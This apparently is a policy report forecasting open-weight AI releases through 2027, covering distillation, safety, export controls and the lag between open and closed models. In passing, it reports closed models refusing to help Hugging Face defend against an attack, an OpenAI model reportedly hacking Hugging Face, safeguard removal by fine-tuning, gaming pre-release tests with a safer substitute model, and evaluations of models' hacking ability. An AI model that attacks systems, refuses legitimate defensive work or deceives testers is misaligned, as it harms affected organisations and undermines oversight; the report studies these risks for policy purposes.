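At the 2025 prices, a customer who moved from closed to open models would have to use about eight times as many tokens to spend the same amount. But if each token takes about the same amount of computing, a chip maker such as Nvidia gains from any increase in use. The prospect of greater demand is therefore a good reason for chip and cloud companies to fund open models, but a much weaker one for a start-up that sells only models.

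### Distillation

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, lets a competitor copy some of a model's abilities for much less than they cost to develop. RedMonk attributes American developers' growing reluctance to publish weights partly to fear of distillation.

A competitor can distil a model through a paid API even if the weights are private, but the developer can watch for suspicious use, limit how much each customer receives and close accounts. It can do none of this once a competitor has downloaded the weights and can generate any number of answers on its own machines. The developer would have to rely on its licence, which may be hard to enforce. Lambert expects leading labs to delay even API access to their best models because of distillation.

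Some companies openly use published models to train their own. Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training Inkling. Moonshot in effect helped an American competitor, but it can learn from Inkling in return because Inkling's weights are also public.

American companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of distilling closed models on a large scale. RedMonk calls the accusations unsubstantiated. Artzi says some people have found supporting evidence, while others doubt that the timing fits or that the method works well enough. If the accusations are true, open models rely partly on work that closed labs paid for. Better protection of closed models would then make open models more expensive to develop, and their developers would have more need to charge.

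### Safety as a reason to close

Anthropic keeps the weights of all its Claude models private. RedMonk reports that the company's main stated concern has consistently been the lack of safeguards on open models, and that it worries about biological and nuclear weapons as well as hacking. RedMonk also sees an obvious commercial incentive. Since both motives favour closed weights, it's impossible to tell from Anthropic's decision which matters more.

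Anthropic's treatment of Claude Mythos Preview is better evidence. In April 2026 the company reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in all the major operating systems and browsers. It gave early access to a small group of trusted organisations instead of selling the model to everyone, which a company that cared only about revenue would have had less reason to do.

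Meta's safety framework of February 2025 set two thresholds. Meta would hold back a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic attack until it had reduced the risk, and it would stop developing any model that uniquely made such an attack possible. Because of the word "uniquely", a model can't cross the second threshold if people could do the same harm with something they already have.

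Thinking Machines made a similar comparison before it released Inkling. It ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access. It also fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests, because users can train away a model's refusals. The company concluded that Inkling would add little risk beyond that of existing open models.

This is a sensible way to judge one release, but it can miss the combined effect of many. If ten developers each publish a model 5% better at some dangerous task than the last, no single release looks important, yet the tenth model is 63% better than the baseline. The result also depends on whether closed models count as available. A closed model may have the same dangerous ability as an open one, but its developer can refuse requests and ban users. Artzi compares this to locking a pistol in a cabinet instead of leaving it on the table.

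Critics reply that closed models' safeguards are weak. An essay by Florian Brand, included in Lambert's reading list, argues that people regularly bypass them and cause real harm, while the dangers of open models remain hypothetical. Safeguards can also obstruct defenders. When an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face in 2026, the leading closed models refused to help with the defence, so Hugging Face turned to Z.ai's open GLM model. But Artzi notes that Hugging Face could at least hold a company responsible for the attack, which might not have been possible if a stranger had been running downloaded weights.

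Thinking Machines proposes to open models in stages, starting with a few users on its own servers and widening access as defenders fix weaknesses. Later stages include fine-tuning on its servers, a service it already sells, so caution also serves its commercial interests, as it does at Anthropic. The company can revoke access at any point before it publishes the weights. It says it has not yet worked out what evidence would justify moving a model to the next stage or holding it back.

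## Could governments end the release of open weights?

A government can order developers in its territory to keep their weights private, and a company with staff and computers there would find the order hard to ignore. By early December 2026, no major government had issued such a general order. The United States had restricted two closed models and discussed banning Chinese models. China had drafted an export list that covers large models, but approval for open publication would be almost automatic. The European Union lets developers publish weights but expects them to test their most powerful models.

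### Published information in American export law

US export rules cover technical knowledge as well as goods, but they exempt published information, meaning information that the public can get and share freely. Weights that anyone can download generally qualify. A company might therefore need permission to send a controlled file to one customer in Beijing, but not to post the same file publicly.

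The Commerce Department kept this exemption in January 2025, when it wrote its first export control on weights. Developers would have needed a licence to export the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, unless they had published the weights. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters in use times the number of training tokens. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters at a time, so Meta would have had to train it on about 400 trillion tokens to reach the limit. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion. The rule of thumb leaves out later training by trial and error, which can take a lot of computing, but few open models of the time would have come close to needing a licence even without the exemption.

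The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. Two months later, in its AI plan, the administration encouraged developers to publish weights.

On 12 June 2026 the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Officials feared that users could get around the models' limits on hacking. Anthropic could not check every customer's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Lawfare, the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model. The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised that any company could download it and run it anywhere. Z.ai almost certainly began preparing the release before the American order, but the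 order made this availability a good selling point.

The legal basis for the order is doubtful because, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out, the export rules do not count "theoretical or potential access" to technology as releasing it. The Commerce Department might answer that customers can distil a model through an API, so access is nearly equivalent to having a copy.

Nobody has tested whether the department could use a similar order against an American developer that was about to publish its weights. The weights would still be unpublished when the order arrived, so the exemption might not protect them. The developer could argue that the order violated the First Amendment, but *Bernstein* and *Junger* left open how far the amendment protects software that people run without reading.

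### The July dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. That month, senior US officials raised the possibility of banning American companies from using Chinese models. On 23 July, American and British government testers published an assessment of K3's hacking ability. Moonshot released the weights on schedule, along with software for running the model efficiently. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, describes heated arguments in Silicon Valley over the release and over Moonshot's growing support for chips that compete with Nvidia's. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was among the defenders of open models.

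By late summer, people in the industry worried that the Commerce Department would punish Chinese developers for distilling American models by adding them to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which Americans may not export controlled goods without a licence. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that by mid-October the department had not done so, and the executive branch had not adopted a comprehensive policy on distillation. Zhou describes a narrower response, made up of bans on government purchases, support for American open models, and technical defences by companies such as Anthropic.

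Adding the developers to the Entity List would have been a poor way to stop Americans from using their models, because the list restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it. Z.ai was already on the list under its former name, Zhipu, when Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM model to defend itself against an attack.

### How capable was Kimi K3 at hacking?

Testers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

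In the first test, ExploitBench, a model receives 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and must turn each into a working attack. It earns credit for intermediate steps, such as crashing the browser or reading memory it should not reach. The last step is running any code the attacker chooses, which lets the attacker take over the target.

The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt has a limit of 100 million tokens.

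| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws turned into full control | Not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | Not stated | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

K3 was therefore better than GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking in June, but well behind the leading closed models. The testers concluded that it could attack a small, poorly defended company on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because nobody was defending it, alarms had no consequences, and the designers had deliberately left a way through.

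K3's one success in ten attempts is weak evidence of how often it would succeed. A true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45% could plausibly produce that result. But attackers with their own copy can keep trying, whereas a company that hosts a closed model can suspend an attacker's account after the first attempt. If K3 succeeds 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success.

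The comparison also makes open models look better in one way and closed models look better in another. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from them. K3's overall score came from ExploitBench alone because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests the two institutes could run.

The assessment gave officials in Washington no obvious reason to act at once, but more worrying results soon followed. In September, an American developer found that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had decided in April was too dangerous to release generally. In a report on Chinese models published on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's Select Committee on China cited this finding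 as evidence that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in hacking. By the committees' own dates, though, the model arrived about five months after Mythos Preview, so the gap had not closed by much. More importantly, anyone could now download a model with an ability that a leading developer had recently decided to withhold.

AISI's own tests support the same conclusion. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on short tasks at four levels of difficulty and on simulated networks. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models shrank during 2026.

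Some evidence of harm also comes from outside the laboratory. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This does not show that the attacker needed that particular model, but a government that wanted to restrict open weights could cite the attack as a reason.

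### What Congress and the Commerce Department did next

The committees had spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese models, and had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They found that companies chose the models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. They compared the models' spread to that of telephone equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress first heard warnings about that equipment in 2012, and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model would be harder to remove, because a company can download it once, modify it, rename it and put it into other products without saying where it came from.

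The comparison is imperfect because Huawei's customers depended on the company for parts and updates, whereas a company that has downloaded a model's weights can run them without contacting the developer. But the committees have a point about new versions, since users still depend on the developer for those.

Their first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. Meta had published Muse Spark Open a month earlier, and Amazon published Ergo eleven days later. If such models are good enough, American companies will lose less from a ban on Chinese ones and have less reason to fight it.

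The Commerce Department meanwhile restricted access to computing power. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, data centres that provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China need a licence for advanced chips, even if the data centres are outside China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they could not buy at home. The rule fits Khawam's argument that export controls can still work on open-weight models if officials apply them before the weights exist.

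A week later, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that the rule and stronger defences against distillation were delaying flagship models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The rule had been in force for only seven days, so it cannot explain much of a delay, though developers may have lost access to chips earlier as data centres prepared for it. According to an article in Just Security, export controls will buy time but not decide who leads in AI, because so many people around the world now build on open models.

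Chip controls could also make Chinese developers more willing to publish the models they do finish, since a developer short of computing power has a reason to let other companies host its models.

### Why Beijing has allowed open releases

China's government could stop its companies from publishing weights. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) explains how China benefits from open models. They have shown that Chinese developers are close to the American ones, and have put Chinese technology into products around the world. Their users may think better of China and buy more from its cloud companies. Releasing them helps start-ups attract investors and staff. Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies' prices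 while the United States tries to hold China back by limiting its access to chips.

Webster thinks Beijing is unlikely to turn against open models once dissidents can use them to organise, although observers often expect it to. Anyone who wants to reach many people in China has to use platforms that check identities and monitor what users write. Developers build some political restrictions into the weights, and the most capable models can require hardware costing millions of dollars. He adds that discontent strong enough to overwhelm the police would threaten the party with or without AI.

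Webster takes the danger of cyberattacks on China more seriously. Chinese banks and power companies can be attacked with a Chinese model as easily as foreign ones can. He thinks it entirely possible that this danger will lead Beijing to tighten control, but notes that it had not done so by August.

In July President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some commentators took this as a promise to keep releasing weights, but Webster disagrees. The phrase goes back to a 2017 government plan, before modern language models existed, and Xi's next point was about security and keeping AI controllable. He ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Xi endorsed openness in general but did not commit China to publishing any particular model, or set a date or level of ability at which it would stop.

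Other analysts put more weight on the risks of more capable models. Mark Witzke, who researches US–China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China might make "the same calculation as the US" and decide that models like Mythos are too dangerous to release, especially with open weights. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

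### China's draft export list

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence, with public comment open until 15 November. The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, according to the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was downloadable when the draft appeared, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) noted, so it would be exempt.

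*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports the limits for large models given by a state-linked social media account. Under these limits, the list would cover any model that was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, has more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten for its abilities. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's two latest Max models have 2.4 trillion, so their successors would probably be covered. The draft would also ban the export of models trained on what the government classifies as core data.

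How much control a developer would face depends on what it does with a listed model. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report the ministry's explanation:

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Publishes the technology as open source | Automatic licence, normally as soon as the developer files |
| Installs the model on its own cloud abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
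| Installs the model on other computers abroad | Ordinary export control |
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Not an export |

Chinese developers would thus have a legal reason to sell access to their models instead of installing them for foreign customers, but publishing weights would require only a little paperwork. The ministry said it wanted to encourage open source.

The draft would ban the export of AI-driven techniques for generating and altering malicious code, with no licences available, and would restrict AI-assisted searching for software flaws. Any strong programming model can do a little of both, so the draft's effect would depend heavily on how officials distinguish a general ability from a prohibited technology. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched a week after the draft appeared. It must have decided to do so before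 16 October, but the draft may still have influenced the decision, because the ministries had already consulted leading companies, according to iFeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

One part of the policy, a registration requirement, took effect immediately. Until the final list comes into force, companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is in the draft and, if it is, register before exporting it. The state-linked account said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". The policy announcement requires only registration, so the word "rights" suggests that officials may treat registration as a form of permission.

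The automatic licence is light regulation, but it would give the ministries notice of each important release. If they later wanted to stop one, they could review the application instead of approving it at once. NIH's application system for genomic data similarly made it easy to exclude Chinese institutions later.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act has applied since August 2025 to developers of general-purpose models on the European market, wherever the developers are based. All of them must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training material. They must also write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, unless they publish the weights and basic technical information under a free and open-source licence.

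That exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents. By the rule of thumb above, a model the size of Muse Spark Open would reach this threshold after training on about 40 trillion tokens, so many flagship open-weight models are probably near or past it.

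Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, models also don't qualify for the open-source exemption if their licences restrict commercial use or limit the number of users. The revenue limits in the licences for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open would probably disqualify them too. The exemption mainly helps developers who release small models under MIT or Apache terms.

The EU's AI Act does not require government approval before release. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a model withdrawn from the market. It could make a company stop distributing weights, but it could not retrieve copies already downloaded.

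### Banning publication

A ban on publishing, a ban on using foreign models and a requirement to test models before release affect different people, although public arguments often treat them as one. A publishing ban applies only to developers in the country that imposes it. Of the five developers in this comparison whose flagship models were open in early December 2026, three are Chinese, one is French and one, Amazon, is American. A US ban would stop only Amazon from publishing, while a Chinese ban would stop three of the five.

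Evasion would be very expensive for the developer itself, which would have to move its researchers and computing abroad, and its government could try to stop that as well. An employee could leak the weights much more easily. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 fits on an ordinary hard drive, and the first LLaMA model leaked within about a week. But the employee would risk prosecution, and a leak would not give users a licence or any prospect of the next version.

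Users could get around one country's ban by downloading a model from another. How much they would lose by switching depends on how much worse the foreign model is and how much work they would have to redo. If the United States and China both banned publication, users would have few strong alternatives, so cooperation between the two governments matters far more than how strict either country's law is.

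### Banning the use of foreign weights

US officials floated this idea in July. It would apply to American companies and leave Moonshot free to publish Kimi K3. Large companies would mostly obey, since regulators can inspect them and they have a lot to lose. The House committees say that replacing a model built into their products can take months of work, and the companies might then pay more for a closed one.

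A small company or an individual could evade a ban on Chinese models at almost no cost by downloading a model from a foreign website, fine-tuning it and renaming it. Even companies that wanted to comply might not know which models their suppliers were using. Officials would also have to decide how much Chinese influence makes a model Chinese. For example, the American company Thinking Machines trained its model Inkling partly on text produced by Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

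A ban on use would do very little to prevent hacking. A criminal who attacks a bank is already breaking the law, and one in another country is outside the ban. A ban makes more sense as protection against hidden faults in the models or dependence on Chinese suppliers. For those purposes, a government could limit the ban to its own agencies and contractors, as the American purchasing bans do, because it can check them more easily.

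### Requiring tests before release

A testing rule prevents publication only if officials can block a model that does badly. AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 about a week after its launch and four days before the weights came out, so a preliminary test can be quick. But neither institute had power over Moonshot, so poor results would not have stopped the release.

A foreign developer could avoid a testing rule by staying out of the market that requires it. Meta's Llama 4 licence excluded people and companies based in the EU. A developer that stays out loses its customers in that market, but people there can still find the weights online. For a start-up that earns most of its money elsewhere, losing those customers may cost less than complying.

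A developer that stays in the market could try to pass testing by submitting a safer version of its model than the one it publishes. Testers can catch the substitution by repeating their tests on the published weights, though by then others will have copies. They also need to test how dangerous the model could become after users modify it. The House committees estimate that someone can remove the safeguards from Z.ai's model with a few thousand dollars of computing, so counting refusals would be a poor measure of the danger. Testers would have to fine-tune the model themselves, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling, and assess the version that no longer refuses.

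## What should we expect of open-weight releases through 2027?

At the end of 2027, between three and five of the eleven leading developers will probably let the public download their best models. Five do now, but the group may well have changed by then. In 2026 Meta closed its flagship, Amazon opened one, and Alibaba did both within about three months. The probabilities below are this report's own estimates, made on 5 December 2026.

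### How far the historical cases apply

An AI developer, like a database company, cannot take back what it has already published, but old weights lose their value faster than old code. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models. On OpenRouter, Meta's share of the text processed by open models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later. The drop is slightly overstated because OpenRouter reported only the ten most used open models each month. Most of these users could still use Llama but had left for better models from other developers before Meta closed its flagship in April 2026.

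Old weights stay in use longer as a base for other people's models. In February 2026 Llama still accounted for 11% of new adaptations on Hugging Face, down from a peak of 44% in August 2024.

Outsiders who fork a model cannot cheaply train its successor, and even well-funded American companies often start from another developer's weights. Hugging Face found that most American open models with over 100 billion parameters published in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026). The few original ones included Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models and Thinking Machines' Inkling.

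The best counterargument is that users don't need a fork if a rival publishes a good substitute. By January 2026 DeepSeek had 31.1% of the open-model text on OpenRouter, and Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, had 27.2%. Switching is fairly easy because the same free programs can run many developers' models. One developer's decision to close its models therefore matters less to users than HashiCorp's decision did.

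Substitution works only while several developers keep publishing. Chinese models processed 72.7% of the open-model text on OpenRouter in January 2026, so a single decision by the Chinese government could remove most of the substitutes. Redis users faced no comparable risk because programmers in many countries could continue developing its open fork, Valkey.

The software cases also do little to show which AI developers are more likely to close their models. The strongest predictor of closure in those cases was control by a single company, and each of the eleven flagships is controlled by a single company.

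### How far behind are open models?

The gap between open and closed models is usually measured as the time since a closed model first did as well as the best open model does now. A shorter lag makes open models more useful, but it also means their developers give up more revenue by publishing them. Estimates of the lag for 2026 range from about two months to ten.

Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, estimates that the best open model lagged the best model of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, its researchers found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model. They repeatedly resampled the test results and counted a match if the open model won in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score.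 Epoch AI earlier estimated an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

Mozilla used a different method to estimate a lag of 4.4 months. It drew on data from METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take people. Closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, and the length closed models could manage was doubling every 5.5 months. A factor of 1.74 is 0.8 of a doubling, and 0.8 × 5.5 is 4.4 months. With this method, the same difference in ability would give a shorter lag if closed models were improving faster.

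The choice of tests makes a larger difference. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks and about 110 comparisons to measure how long open models took to pass a given score after a closed model first did. The lag was four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. The authors suspect that developers of open models train towards the public tests, deliberately or not.

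The private tests may exaggerate the gap, though. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other hosting companies, whose software sometimes makes the models perform slightly worse. Lambert similarly writes on Interconnects AI that open models are far behind on a few unusual tests but surprisingly strong on many others.

Open-weight models also lag behind closed models at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on short tasks and about seven months older on simulated networks. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

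*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of the lag, using a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared in the 29 days since. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

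| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General index, counting statistical ties | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, same period | General index, open model must score higher | 6 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Private tests | 8–10 months |
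| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General index, on one day | 3 months |

For ordinary use, open-weight models lag closed ones by roughly three to six months. The lag is probably longer for unfamiliar problems, which developers cannot prepare for. All these figures leave out models that the closed labs have built but not released, so they understate the labs' lead.

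### The gap that was supposed to reach zero

In June 2026 a chart of the shrinking gap between open models and the frontier was circulating online. Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to it and extended the line until the gap reached zero, around 3 December 2026. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) jokingly announced that an open model would reach the frontier on that day.

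Dborin did not believe the chart, which used a single index, so he repeated the exercise with 18 benchmarks from the same testing company. He found that open models lagged by an average of just under five months, with almost no trend. In coding, they had quickly gone from 15 months behind to one or two, but on most other tests the gap had grown moderately.

Raschka's figure of 93 days shows that the line's forecast was wrong. That figure comes from a newer index designed for comparisons over time, so this is not an exact test, but the difference between the indices is unlikely to explain three months. The flat average of nearly five months was closer, but still too pessimistic by this measure.

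The original chart slopes down partly because it starts near a peak. On the index behind it, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* redrew the chart with Epoch's index and did not find the same sharp drop at the end. Raschka's figures for individual releases show no steady decline either. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta published it in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 95 and Ergo 175.

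In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say they think the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles rather than along a single trend line. A closed lab makes an advance, such as training models to reason at length, and others then work out how to copy it. By their tests, open models have taken half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before. The mechanism is plausible, but there have been only three eras, so the halving rests on two comparisons.

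Dborin's example is a reason to give little weight to a similar extrapolation from Mozilla's figures. In those figures, the task length of open models doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, in the second half of 2027.

### Lambert's warning of American restrictions

In *6 months to live for open models* (12 July 2026), Lambert warned that the US government might soon act against open weights. He thought the most likely step was a ban or indefinite delay of any open model clearly better than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2, and he expected such a model within six months.

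Lambert was right about the models. In Amazon's own software engineering test, which used tasks kept out of Ergo's training, Ergo (65.4) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (58.6) both beat GPT-5.5 (55.3) and Opus 4.8 (40.8). But the US government did not stop either release. Mozilla's technology chief wrote in September that the government had "debated a ban and declined it". A general ban looks very unlikely in the roughly five weeks left of Lambert's six months.

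He also reported talk of a narrower order that would probably cover only Chinese models and government use. This has partly happened, as American agencies have since restricted purchases of such models. He saw a way out if an American company published an equally capable model. He doubted that Meta would do so, but Meta and Amazon both published large models within five months.

His warning is hard to score as a forecast because he wrote it to rally opposition, and if it helped do so, it made the outcome he predicted less likely. It is still a useful caution against assuming that officials will act as soon as a model crosses some level of ability.

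### What would count as an open flagship?

A forecast needs a rule that people who disagree would apply in the same way. Here, a developer's flagship is the most capable general-purpose model it has launched to the public by 30 November 2027. The flagship counts as open if anyone can download its main weights on 31 December 2027, whatever the licence. The month between the two dates allows for Chinese developers, who usually release weights ten days to two weeks after launch.

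A flagship model still counts as open if the developer holds back extra features, as Alibaba did with image features in Qwen3.8-Max. Releasing an older or smaller model is not enough, so Muse Spark Open would not make Meta's flagship open. If a developer stops making general models, we judge the developer by its last flagship.

This rule leaves out most of what people download. 华尔街见闻 reports that models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of Hugging Face downloads for which the size is known, and those with over 100 billion for only 1%. Downloads understate the use of large models, since a hosting company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers. Still, a developer could stop releasing its flagship's weights and remain very popular. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B received over 13,000 likes in its first month, a record for the site, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月*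 (2026).

### A two-state calculation

The simplest forecast uses the same two probabilities for every developer. Each year, an open flagship closes with probability *p* and a closed one opens with probability *q*. The counts for estimating *p* and *q* come from the eleven developers' year-end positions.

| Year | Open at the start | Of these, closed by the end | Closed at the start | Of these, open by the end |
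|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 1 (Mistral) |
| 2025 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 2 (Moonshot, Z.ai) |
| 2026 | 5 | 1 (Meta) | 6 | 1 (Amazon) |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 23 | 4 |

So *p* is 1/10, or 10%, and *q* is 4/23, or 17.4%. If these rates never changed, the share of open flagships would eventually settle where as many developers open each year as close:

**long-run open share = q / (p + q) = 0.174 / (0.100 + 0.174) ≈ 63%**

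That is seven of the eleven. The change would be gradual, and the expected number at the end of 2027 is 5 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.174, or about 5.5.

Five moves are far too few to support this precision. If the moves were random draws, the true *p* could plausibly be anything from under 1% to about 45%, and *q* from 5% to 39%. Combining the extremes gives a long-run share from 10% to 99%. One more closure would have cut the estimate from 63% to 47%. Without Meta's closure, it would have been 100%.

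The estimates also depend on which developers the table includes. It covers companies that are prominent now, so it leaves out some that closed and then lost prominence. According to Epoch AI's list of models, for example, the Chinese start-up 01.AI published the weights of Yi-34B in November 2023 but offered Yi-Large only through an API the following May. Adding that move raises *p* to 2/11 and lowers the long-run share to 49%. The annual count also misses Alibaba's brief opening in 2026.

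The worst assumption behind the 17% annual rate of opening is that developers are interchangeable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Alibaba account for 15 of the 23 closed years and none of the four openings. The other four developers that started closed opened in four of their eight closed years. Amazon's publication of its best model this year is therefore not a good reason to give Anthropic a 17% chance of doing the same next year.

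### Estimates for each developer

These estimates start from the two-state rates and adjust for each developer's record, business and warning signs. The last column lists one observation that would change the estimate substantially, and the approximate new figure.

| Developer | Flagship now | Chance that it is open at the end of 2027 | Observation that would move the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
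| OpenAI | Closed | 1–4% | It publishes a current GPT-6 model: up to 25% |
| Anthropic | Closed | 0.5–2% | It publishes the weights of any Claude model: up to 5% |
| Google | Closed | 1–4% | A new Gemma model matches the current Gemini: up to 10% |
| xAI | Closed | 3–8% | It publishes a flagship within three months of launch: up to 25% |
| Alibaba | Closed | 15–30% | It publishes Qwen4-Max by the summer: up to 45% |
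| Meta | Closed | 8–18% | It publishes Muse Wonder while that is still its best model: up to 40% |
| Amazon | Open | 65–80% | It launches a stronger model only on its own cloud: down to 20% |
| Mistral | Open | 75–88% | It launches a flagship and gives no date for the weights: down to 35% |
| DeepSeek | Open | 80–92% | Its next flagship has a licence with a revenue limit: down to 70% |
| Moonshot | Open | 75–88% | It waits over two months to publish a flagship: down to 50% |
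| Z.ai | Open | 65–82% | It launches GLM-5.5 and gives no date for the weights: down to 40% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earn money from exclusive access to their best models, so they would lose more than anyone else by publishing them. OpenAI and Google can use gpt-oss and Gemma to satisfy people who want open weights. xAI's figure is slightly higher because it has twice published old flagships and might one day publish one before its replacement is ready.

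Alibaba is the hardest to predict of the companies that are now closed. It briefly opened its flagship in August, and it launches models so often that it may have to decide several more times before the end of 2027 whether to open one.

Meta can change its mind quickly. It promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 five days after launching it as a closed model (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*). Meta also announced an independent board for model releases, but it is too early to judge the board's effect. Meta currently tends to open a model when a better one is ready. A company can release weights regularly this way for years without ever having an open flagship.

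Amazon has a good reason to keep releasing open models, since Ergo brings customers to its cloud and chips. But Millward reports that Amazon plans to run other companies' models on the same fast chips, so it doesn't strictly need its own open model to sell the chips. Ergo is also about six months behind the best closed models, and Amazon would give up far more by publishing a successor that matched them. Amazon's range is lower than Mistral's because it has made only one such release so far.

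Mistral has changed its release policy before, but it has little to gain by withholding its weights now. In Amazon's results for DeepSWE, a software engineering test, Mistral Large 4 scored 59.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9. Customers can download Kimi, so Mistral would struggle to charge much for exclusive access to its own model.

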